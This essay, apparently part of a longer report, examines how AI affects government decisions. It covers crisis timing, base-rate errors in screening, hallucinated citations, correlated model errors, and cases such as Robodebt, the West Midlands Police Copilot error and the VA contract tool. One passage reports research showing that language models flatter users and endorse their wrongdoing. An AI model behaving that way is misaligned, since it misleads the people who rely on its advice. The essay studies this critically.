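States have more choice than traders about how fast to decide, because the pressure to act quickly depends on what a country would lose by waiting. A country whose missile submarines would survive any surprise attack can wait and still hit back, so its rival gains little by striking first. Governments can also build in delay. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted an action followed by a pause in which both powers could step back. Llewellyn Thompson, the government's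 leading Soviet expert, insisted on 24 hours between announcing the blockade and enforcing it, so that Moscow could send new instructions to its ships.

Such pauses would be especially useful after an accident involving AI. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) cites an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which an adversary's weapon accidentally killed Americans. Participants were more willing to retaliate if the weapon used AI than if only a human operator was involved. The country whose weapon caused the deaths would need time to explain what had gone wrong.

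### The case for speed

Faster analysis doesn't have to mean faster decisions. Suppose a government must answer an ultimatum in 48 hours, and its staff need 40 hours to gather and summarise the evidence, which leaves the leaders eight hours to decide. If AI cuts the staff work to ten hours, the leaders have 38 hours.

The invented office could make the same choice and keep its caseload at 50 a day after buying the AI. Its reviewers would still have 96 minutes for each case. At a 2 percent error rate and a 75 percent catch rate, 0.25 wrong decisions a day would get through, half as many as before. The office could even double its caseload without letting through more wrong decisions than before, if reviewers still caught 75 percent of them with 48 minutes per case. The thirtyfold rise came from using all the saved time for more cases, which is tempting for any office with a backlog or a budget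 to cut.

Earlier warning also gives decision-makers more time. In October 1962 American intelligence estimated that the Cuban missiles could be fully operational within two weeks, and that the Soviets had probably begun installing them in early September. Finding the missiles two weeks sooner would have given Kennedy about twice as long to decide. Faster analysis might have helped, but it could not have replaced photographs that nobody had yet taken.

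Delay can also cause deaths, as it did in China's famine. If 1,000 families a day apply to an office that can decide only 50 claims a day, the backlog grows by 950 claims every day. Kennedy valued the six days he had to deliberate in October 1962, but in the same interview he complained that without pressure from the president "you can wait while the world collapses". His government had needed many weeks to answer a Soviet note because so many departments and allies had to agree.

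AI might also slow a crisis down. Chivvis and Kavanagh, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, gathered experts to work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that would propose military options and predict the consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. They would also have had a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest to check while the public demanded action.

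Chivvis and Kavanagh think this slowness could leave the United States always reacting to its adversary. It could also improve the decision if the assistant raised options the group had overlooked. Their evidence comes from one workshop in which nobody used a real system, and the experts had good reason to question advice from an unfamiliar system. Officials who have seen a system give good advice for a year may question its advice less, particularly when time is short. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because people might hesitate to contradict it.

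## Does more information lead to better decisions?

AI gives officials more information as well as more speed. It can search more records, summarise longer files and answer questions that nobody would have had time to look up. Some of this improves decisions, but psychologists found decades ago that extra information can make people much more confident in a judgement without improving it.

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students an account of a real man's life in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes and estimated how likely they were to be right.

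| What they had read | Answers correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few basic facts | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Plus his childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| Plus his school and college years | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Plus his army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

As people received more information, their accuracy barely changed, but their confidence rose by about 20 percentage points. Guessing would have scored 20 percent. People also changed fewer answers after each instalment, which suggests that they were fitting the new facts to a view they had already formed.

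Paul Slovic found the same pattern among eight experienced handicappers, people who predict horse races for a living. Each chose the facts he most wanted from a list of 88, such as the horse's recent results and the weight it would carry. He then predicted 40 past races, with the horses' names removed, using his five favourite facts, then ten, then 20, then 40. The handicappers picked the winner about 17 percent of the time whether they had five facts or 40. Their confidence rose from just under 20 percent, close to their actual success rate, to more than 30 percent. Slovic described the work in an unpublished 1973 paper, and it became famous through *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which Richards Heuer wrote for the CIA.

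These were small experiments, and Oskamp's questions may have been impossible to answer from the text, in which case nobody could have improved. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) addressed that objection in *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence* by giving American college football fans more and more statistics about each game. The fans' confidence rose faster than their accuracy, but a statistical model given the same figures kept improving. The extra statistics were useful, but people couldn't combine them. This is a good argument for using software to combine information, but a much weaker one for using it to give officials longer briefings.

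### Searching a whole population

AI also lets an institution screen far more people, which creates a problem when what it is looking for is rare. Suppose a government searches 10 million people for 1,000 who are planning a serious crime. Its test correctly classifies 99 percent of the 1,000 and 99 percent of everyone else.

The test flags 990 of the 1,000 guilty people. It also flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 innocent people, or 1 percent. So fewer than 1 percent of the people it flags are planning anything. An official who has heard that the test is "99 percent accurate" may well believe that a flagged person is 99 percent likely to be guilty.

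Adding more databases can lead a government to flag more innocent people. If it checks 10 million innocent people for 20 unrelated warning signs, each of which wrongly picks out 1 percent of them, and flags anyone who shows at least one sign, it will flag about 18 percent, or 1.8 million.

A second test can make the search workable. The figures below apply if each further test is also right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent of the other tests' errors.

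| | Real cases left | Innocent people left | Share who are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| After the second test | 980 | 1,000 | 49.5% |
| After the third test | 970 | 10 | 99% |

This result depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. If half the innocent people flagged by the first test have something in their records that also makes the second test flag them, about 50,500 innocent people will be flagged by both, and only 1.9 percent of the people flagged by both will be real cases. In the Child Benefit checks, a second model using the same airline data would have made the same errors about cancelled trips. The payroll check was useful because an employer's records don't depend on an airline's.

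The second test must also take little staff time and do little harm. At an hour per person, checking 100,980 people would take about 60 investigators a year. If the second test is a police raid, it harms innocent people before it clears them.

Another solution is to search fewer people. Ordinary detective work might narrow the search to 100,000 people, including 900 of the 1,000 real cases. A single test would then flag 891 real cases and 991 innocent people, so 47 percent of those flagged would be real. But the search would miss 109 of the 1,000 real cases instead of ten.

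### How AI can spoil the information

All these calculations depend on the records being true. Faster analysis could not have corrected China's false grain reports, and language models can add new falsehoods.

Hallucinated citations are hard to spot because references follow a predictable pattern. A model can easily produce a believable author, a real journal and a title that journal might print, so a reader has to look the article up to check that it exists.

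A summary can mislead without inventing anything if it leaves out the most important qualification. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten language models. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain overly broad claims, such as a claim about patients in general based on a result about the patients in one trial. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. Developers have since released better models, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. The effect would matter a good deal in government. For example, the dissent about Iraq's aluminium tubes was a minority view in a long document, and a summary of the majority's conclusions could have dropped it without saying anything false.

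Models also tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers on questions about personal conduct. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did. On questions from an internet forum where readers had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, the models sided with that person about half the time. Users trusted the flattering answers more. The questions were mostly about quarrels between friends, partners and relatives, so the figures may not apply to intelligence reports.

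When an AI adviser flatters its users, its agreement is nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose an analyst is 60 percent sure of a theory and asks the adviser about it. If the adviser endorses 90 percent of correct theories and 80 percent of wrong ones, its agreement should raise the analyst's confidence only to 63 percent. An analyst who mistakes the adviser for a frank one, which would endorse 90 percent of correct theories but only 20 percent of wrong ones, will go up to 87 percent.

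### The football match that never happened

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police at first planned for visiting fans to attend. On 1 October the force held a video meeting with Dutch commanders who had policed serious disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi played Ajax. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the British officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. The force then began to favour a ban on visiting fans.

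The decision went through a safety advisory group, a panel convened by the city council. Police briefed the group on 7 October. The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale, and a senior officer replied by letter on 10 October. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa not to give the visitors any tickets. The prime minister called this the wrong decision, and the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, this time with a longer written report from the police.

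That report stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the findings of the chief inspector of constabulary, who reviews police forces for the government. One person from the force told inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination" from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

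The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. The others mostly exaggerated what had happened in Amsterdam.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 officers were deployed | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group |
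| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report recorded one assault on one driver |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of parliament, cites confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam, like the football match, began with a Copilot query, though it does not identify them all. At least one error, the figure of 5,000 officers in Amsterdam, seems to have been human. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned that number about a match in Paris, and the chief constable later described the Amsterdam figure as a "professional assumption".

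The West Ham match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in a report written a week after the ban. The letter of 10 October already contained some of the AI material, so that material could have influenced the group. But Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their briefing on 16 October, when the group made its decision.

Cooke attributed the force's errors mainly to confirmation bias. The force had official Dutch reports of who went into the canal, yet it got the facts the wrong way round. It also had intelligence that people in Birmingham were talking about arming themselves against the visitors, yet it presented the visitors as the main danger. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told parliament that the force "sought only the evidence to support their desired position", according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over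 Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.

The force would probably have recommended a ban without Copilot, since it was already exaggerating genuine events. A ban might have been defensible, because the risk of disorder was real. Copilot made it easy for officers to find more support for a conclusion they had already reached and were not inclined to question.

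The force's intelligence unit could catch such errors, but some of the material in the report of 24 October never went through it, and the unit's commander had no part in writing the report. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in December and again in January that AI had not produced the West Ham claim. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally. Others in the force knew about Copilot by the second hearing but had not told him. Guildford apologised and stepped down under pressure.

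The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced in August that it was investigating Guildford and four others. One is a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

The use of Copilot was apparently unauthorised, which made the error harder to find, because managers can't ask for extra checks on AI output they don't know about. Hidden use may be common. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work on public-sector AI in Britain, and several described council staff using ChatGPT secretly. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how many staff do this.

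### South Africa's AI policy

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national policy on AI, and the government published it for comment on 10 April 2026. The 86-page draft listed 67 references. About two weeks later, the news outlet News24 reported that at least six of them were fictitious (Moonstone, *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*). Some of the fictitious references named real journals, including *AI & Society*, whose editors confirmed that they had never published the articles.

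South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft AI policy on 26 April. He said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) reports that the draft had called for meaningful human oversight of important AI decisions.

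Several groups could have noticed the problem. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports Malatsi's statement that his side gave the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards. But he also admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography", which Whitehead (2026) used as a headline. Malatsi told parliament that the department found out from the press, according to the news site iAfrica. The department has since suspended two officials.

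A small check would probably have revealed that some references were fake. If six of 67 references are fake, someone who looks up 20 at random has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of the fakes. At five minutes each, that takes less than two hours. Skipping the check has delayed South Africa's AI policy by about a year. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the new draft is due to reach the cabinet by March 2027 and that the public can comment only after that.

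Nobody has shown that the fake references changed what the policy proposed. Officials may have chosen the proposals first and added the references afterwards. That seems even more likely for a South African white paper on immigration, in which News24 found more than 100 fabricated references. iAfrica reports that the paper listed them at the end but never cited them in the text. References like these mislead readers rather than the people who write the policy, because readers will think the proposals rest on more research than they do.

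A judgment that cites invented sources can reach the right result. In Johannesburg, an acting judge ruled on where a separated couple's children should go to school and cited at least 11 cases that were fictitious or inaccurate. Three appeal judges upheld the ruling, though one of them referred the acting judge for investigation (Broughton, 2026, *Acting Judge Told to Explain Possible Ai 'Hallucinations' in Judgment*). The parents were still entitled to a decision based on real law. In another case, a court halted disciplinary proceedings against three municipal employees because the chairperson may have relied on legal authorities invented by AI (Moyo, 2026, *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*).

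Officials elsewhere have made similar mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes a US government report on children's health that cited nonexistent studies, and a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency in which 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong.

We can't tell from these examples how often such errors happen, just as we can't from the famous human failures, because outsiders mostly check documents that are public and controversial. Human writers also misuse sources. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation Accuracy in Medical Journal Articles*, pooled earlier studies and found that about a quarter of the citations in medical papers misrepresented their source in some way, and about 12 percent did so seriously. A false description of a real article can be harder to catch than an invented article, because the reader has to find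 the real one and read it.

### Records that nobody has time to read

Software can also find true and important information that people would never have found. In 2021 California ordered its counties to find and strike out racial covenants, old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home. Santa Clara County has more than 24 million deed documents. In *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to find the clauses and estimated that it saved 86,500 hours of work.

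Hallucination matters much less in a task like this because the model points to a passage in a real deed, which a person can read in a few seconds. The reader's check is also close to the independent second test that makes the results of a search for rare cases reliable. The weak point is that the model can miss relevant deeds. The county can estimate how often this happens by having people read a random sample of the deeds the model did not flag.

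The same tools could bring contrary evidence to people who aren't looking for it. If West Midlands Police had asked a model to list every disagreement between its draft and the official Dutch reports, the model would very likely have found the passage about the canal. Software could also compare records that separate offices hold, such as the unlinked databases behind some military targeting. A program that looked up all 67 of South Africa's references in library catalogues would have flagged the missing articles in minutes, without any judgement about AI policy.

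The wording of an official's request affects what an AI returns. An official who asks for evidence that the visiting fans are dangerous will get a list, and its length will depend mainly on how long the official keeps asking. Asking what happened in Amsterdam, and which document records each event, gives a model that tends to agree with its users less to agree with, and it gives the reader sources to check. Neither wording helps if the official has already decided and ignores the answer, as may have happened at West Midlands Police, which had the Dutch reports before it wrote its own.

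## How does one fault produce thousands of wrong decisions?

One gap in travel records led HMRC to suspect hundreds of eligible families in Northern Ireland. A single fault like this can cause far more wrong decisions when many offices share one model.

Suppose 100 benefit offices each have to interpret a new rule, and each has a 5 percent chance of misreading it. If they work independently, an average of five will misread it, and there is only about a 1 percent chance that more than ten will. Now suppose all 100 use one model, which also has a 5 percent chance of misreading the rule. The average is still five offices, but there is a 95 percent chance that no office gets the rule wrong and a 5 percent chance that all 100 do.

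Sharing a model also affects people who apply more than once. If three independent offices each wrongly refuse 5 percent of qualified applicants, all three will refuse the same qualified applicant 0.0125 percent of the time, or once in 8,000. If the offices share a model that always gives the same applicant the same answer, all three will refuse 5 percent of qualified applicants, or one in 20.

The shared model is better for someone who needs approval from all three offices, such as a builder applying for permits. Under the shared model, 5 percent of qualified applicants get at least one wrong refusal, compared with about 14 percent when the three offices decide independently. Independent offices are better for someone who needs only one approval out of three, such as a job seeker.

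### Employers with the same vendor

The best real data on this come from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and trained models to recommend people who played like an employer's existing staff. Applicants the model did not recommend were unlikely to get any further.

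Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were not recommended for any of them. Pymetrics rejected about 42 percent of applications on average. If the ten decisions had been independent and each had that rejection rate, only about one applicant in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten. This estimate is rough because rejection rates varied by position, but when Bommasani and colleagues accounted for those differences, they still found more applicants rejected for every position than chance would produce.

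Pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly one afternoon was judged on that result by every employer they applied to through Pymetrics in that period. Pymetrics also used 42 of the models for positions at more than one company.

Some of these repeated rejections may have been correct, since several employers may have good reason to turn down the same weak candidate. The data don't show who would have done the job well. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. However, the researchers made the invented applicants about equally appealing, which would remove much of the agreement that real differences between people produce.

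A shared model can also make decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

In this example with invented numbers, only one of three candidates is good. A firm's own interviewer recognises her 70 percent of the time and otherwise ranks all three at random. An algorithm recognises her 80 percent of the time and otherwise ranks them at random too. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring her.

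| | Other firm uses an interviewer | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an interviewer | 48.5% | 45.7% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.3% | 46.7% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 46.7 percent chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 48.5 percent if both had kept their interviewers. Two interviewers rarely both overlook her, so when one firm misses her, the other will often spot her. When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list.

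The loss here is small. The chance that either firm hires the good candidate falls from 97 to about 93 percent, and an algorithm that recognised her more than 91 percent of the time would cause no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market of this general kind, concludes that the danger to overall welfare does not seem grave.

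### Different models with the same mistakes

Using models from several companies reduces correlated error less than an institution might hope, because those models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The two best models available may therefore give an office a less independent second opinion than two mediocre ones would.

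Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing independently, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. However, in a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

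Newer models show the same overlap on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On 98 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

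The vote included several weak models, so it is not surprising that it lost to the best one. It is fairer to compare the vote with what the same 15 models would have achieved if their errors had been unrelated. The models averaged about 75 percent accuracy, and a majority of 15 independent voters that accurate would be right about 98 percent of the time, so shared mistakes took away most of the benefit of voting.

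Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. By the standard formula, averaging three forecasters reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones when the correlation is 0.77, and 2.1 when it is 0.2. GPT-4o is an old model, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that better models' errors would overlap more.

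Choosing models for their differences removes about one wrong answer in ten under majority voting, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The benefit is modest partly because the models have few differences.

These measurements can underestimate how much models have in common if they include only similar models, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains. When two models both miss a hard question, that is weak evidence that they share a fault. But a question's difficulty is judged by how other models do on it. If all the models share a fault, the questions it makes them miss will look hard.

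People share mistakes too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that on one set of skin images, dermatologists succeeded and failed on the same cases more often than the models did. The dermatologists had presumably learned from similar textbooks, much as the analysts who believed in Iraq's mobile laboratories had relied on one informant. An office that replaces 100 people with one model may therefore lose less independence than it seems. A second opinion helps most when the second judge makes different mistakes from the first, as people and AI did in the study of pooled medical diagnoses.

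### Many firms selling at once

Financial authorities worry about shared models because markets need people to disagree. Suppose 20 funds each have a 5 percent chance of deciding to sell a certain bond each day. If they decide independently, about one sells on a typical day, and it can probably find a buyer among the others. If they all use the same model, nobody sells on most days, but on about one day in 20 they all sell and the price collapses. Much simpler programs produced a similar rush of selling in the flash crash of 2010.

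The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react the same way under stress, making a shock worse. It also warned that weaknesses common to widely used models could leave some households or businesses without a service. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025), members of an advisory group raised the concern that similar models could cause correlated errors across firms even if the models came from different vendors, a problem Kim and colleagues measured.

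These warnings are about what could happen, and regulators have little data to check them against. The FSB, an international body that monitors the financial system, said in October 2025 that market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers were especially hard to track. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament in April 2026 that the Bank was testing whether AI "herding" could amplify a sell-off, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

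### Robodebt

Three governments made large correlated errors before language models were in general use. The Australian and Michigan programs followed fixed rules, and the Dutch authorities combined a strict rule with a risk score.

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 as a way to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office supplied only their pay for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program divided the year's pay by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported, the department asked for evidence that the report was true. Anyone who could not provide it got a demand for money.

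A student might earn $26,000 in the first half of the tax year and nothing in the second half, when she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. The program would assume she earned $1,000 every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden $13,000. The same calculation is correct for someone with steady pay, so the errors fell on people with irregular work. An expert who advised the official inquiry writes on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't match.

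The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,000 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts, The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports.

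The scheme continued for more than four years, although officials had reason to doubt it from the start. In 2014 the Department of Social Services received advice that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal.

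By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. A second senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. (The commission cleared the four other people it investigated of corrupt conduct.)

People who challenged their debts at a tribunal sometimes won. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against averaging, and others made similar decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the royal commission, a formal public inquiry, found that the department neither appealed against these rulings nor changed its method. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, where the decisions would have become public. Without an appeal, each ruling settled only one person's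 case, and the program kept making the same mistake with everyone else.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read the key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is fewer than one decision per person per week, and a search for "averaging" would have found the relevant ones without anyone having to read them all. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for picking out rulings that raise important legal questions and showing them to senior officials.

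In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law, and in November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. The following year it cancelled all debts based on averaging. A class action led to about $112 million in payments in 2022. After new evidence emerged, the Federal Court approved a second settlement in June 2026, which adds $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

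### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar error with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013 to detect fraud. One of its rules spread a worker's pay evenly over a three-month quarter, so a person who lost a job halfway through could seem to have been earning while claiming benefits. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using. If nobody answered within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud. The claimant had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take both from wages and tax refunds.

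The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015, a few months after claimants sued. It then reviewed the findings it had made since 2013 and reported separate error rates for those with and without staff involvement.

| How the agency had decided | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

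That is about 44,000 false findings. The lower rate in the second row could mean that staff caught many errors, or that they handled cases with stronger evidence. Suppose both groups started with 85 false findings in every 100, and staff kept all 15 correct ones. Staff would have had to throw out about 73 of the 85 false findings, or 86 percent, to bring the error rate down to 44 percent, so even very good reviewers can't make a process accurate if most of the findings that reach them are wrong.

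In Michigan, people often did not complain in time because they did not know about the decisions against them. Many found out when the state took their tax refund, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The agency finished its review in 2017, nearly four years after MiDAS began. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. For years it interpreted the law as entitling parents to nothing if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the fees. A parent who had received €10,000 and fell €200 short could have to repay all of it. Officials also treated families as suspects for using a particular childcare agency, and in one 2014 case they stopped payments to hundreds of families at once.

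From 2013, a risk score helped select which applications staff checked. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the score took account of whether an applicant was a Dutch national, which was unlawful and discriminatory. The score affected whom officials checked, but the ruinous demands came from how officials read the law. An office without computers could have made the same mistake, though it would probably have affected fewer families.

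Dutch parents could go to court, but the highest administrative court accepted the strict reading until October 2019. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had wronged the families in the 2014 case and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, and its successors have recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

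In all three countries, citizens had to prove the authorities wrong. This made the fault hard for the authorities to see, because each person who could not find old payslips or receipts looked like another successful detection.

### The contracts at Veterans Affairs

In February 2025 President Donald Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, had about 76,000 contracts, or about 2,500 to review each day. The job of sorting them went to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team. He had no experience of government or health care, and he finished the first version of an AI tool to do this on his second day.

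ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code. The tool used a language model to extract each contract's value and then decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel it. Lavingia told the model to spare anything that directly supported patient care, but did not explain how the VA worked or which contracts the law required.

The tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. This limit affected every long contract in the same way, because the early pages usually contain little about what the work is for. In one case the model filled in every field as "not found" and still labelled the contract "munchable". ProPublica found that the contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

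The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were already in a public database, so the tool did not need a language model for this step.

The tool probably made more errors in favour of cancelling contracts than of keeping them. Lavingia added instructions after seeing early results, and the only ones ProPublica could trace to past mistakes concerned contracts the tool had failed to flag.

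The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia acknowledged that it made mistakes but said VA staff later corrected the errors in contract values, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He also said he had to use an older model because the VA had already bought it. The VA says its decisions went through several reviews by its own experts and senior staff.

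ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled by June 2025, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The tool may not have caused those cancellations, and some may not have been mistakes. Two dozen is about 1 percent of the flagged contracts, so staff may have rejected most of the tool's suggestions. But the VA had disclosed so little that the real number of cancellations among them could be much higher. ProPublica later reported that Democrats on the Senate committee that oversees the VA had counted 655 cancelled contracts in all, without establishing how many the tool had flagged.

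It is also unclear how much time the reviewers had. Before Lavingia arrived, some staff had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one e-mail limited the justification to 255 characters. If the same conditions applied to the tool's list, experts would have had about two sentences to explain why a ceiling lift mattered.

### Finding and fixing a shared fault

Sharing a rule or model also has advantages, such as removing noise. People with identical claims get the same answer wherever they live, and that answer is usually right if the model is good.

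A shared fault is also easier to notice. Suppose one victim in 500 gets somebody to investigate. A mistake that affects 100 people then has an 18 percent chance of being discovered, while one that affects 10,000 is almost certain to be. Software is also easier to examine than a person's judgement. ProPublica could find the 10,000-character limit by reading the code. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 past applicants to see how each would have fared if they had applied everywhere. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. Nobody could ask hundreds of hiring managers to repeat their old decisions in this way.

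Once someone admits a shared fault, every decision it affected can be corrected together. Australia cancelled hundreds of thousands of debts with one policy decision. If each debt had been wrong for its own reason, officials would have had to investigate them separately. At two hours per debt, that would have taken about 500 people a full year. Victims of the same fault can also sue together. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $4,000 debt, but a class action spreads the legal costs across the whole group.

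Yet Robodebt continued for almost three years after it became a public controversy. The government was slow to correct it because officials defended it, and they had more to lose as the number of victims grew. An office can quietly refund ten people it has wrongly charged, but conceding Carney's point in 2017 would have called into question every debt the department had calculated the same way.

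## What part has AI played in mistaken military strikes?

An error in a target database can spread like the averaging rule in Robodebt, because everyone who plans from the database repeats it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed an elementary school in the city of Minab. An American database still listed the building as part of the military base next door. The US military was using AI to plan its strikes that day, and people have since blamed the AI, the database and the officers who relied on them.

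### From a database entry to a strike

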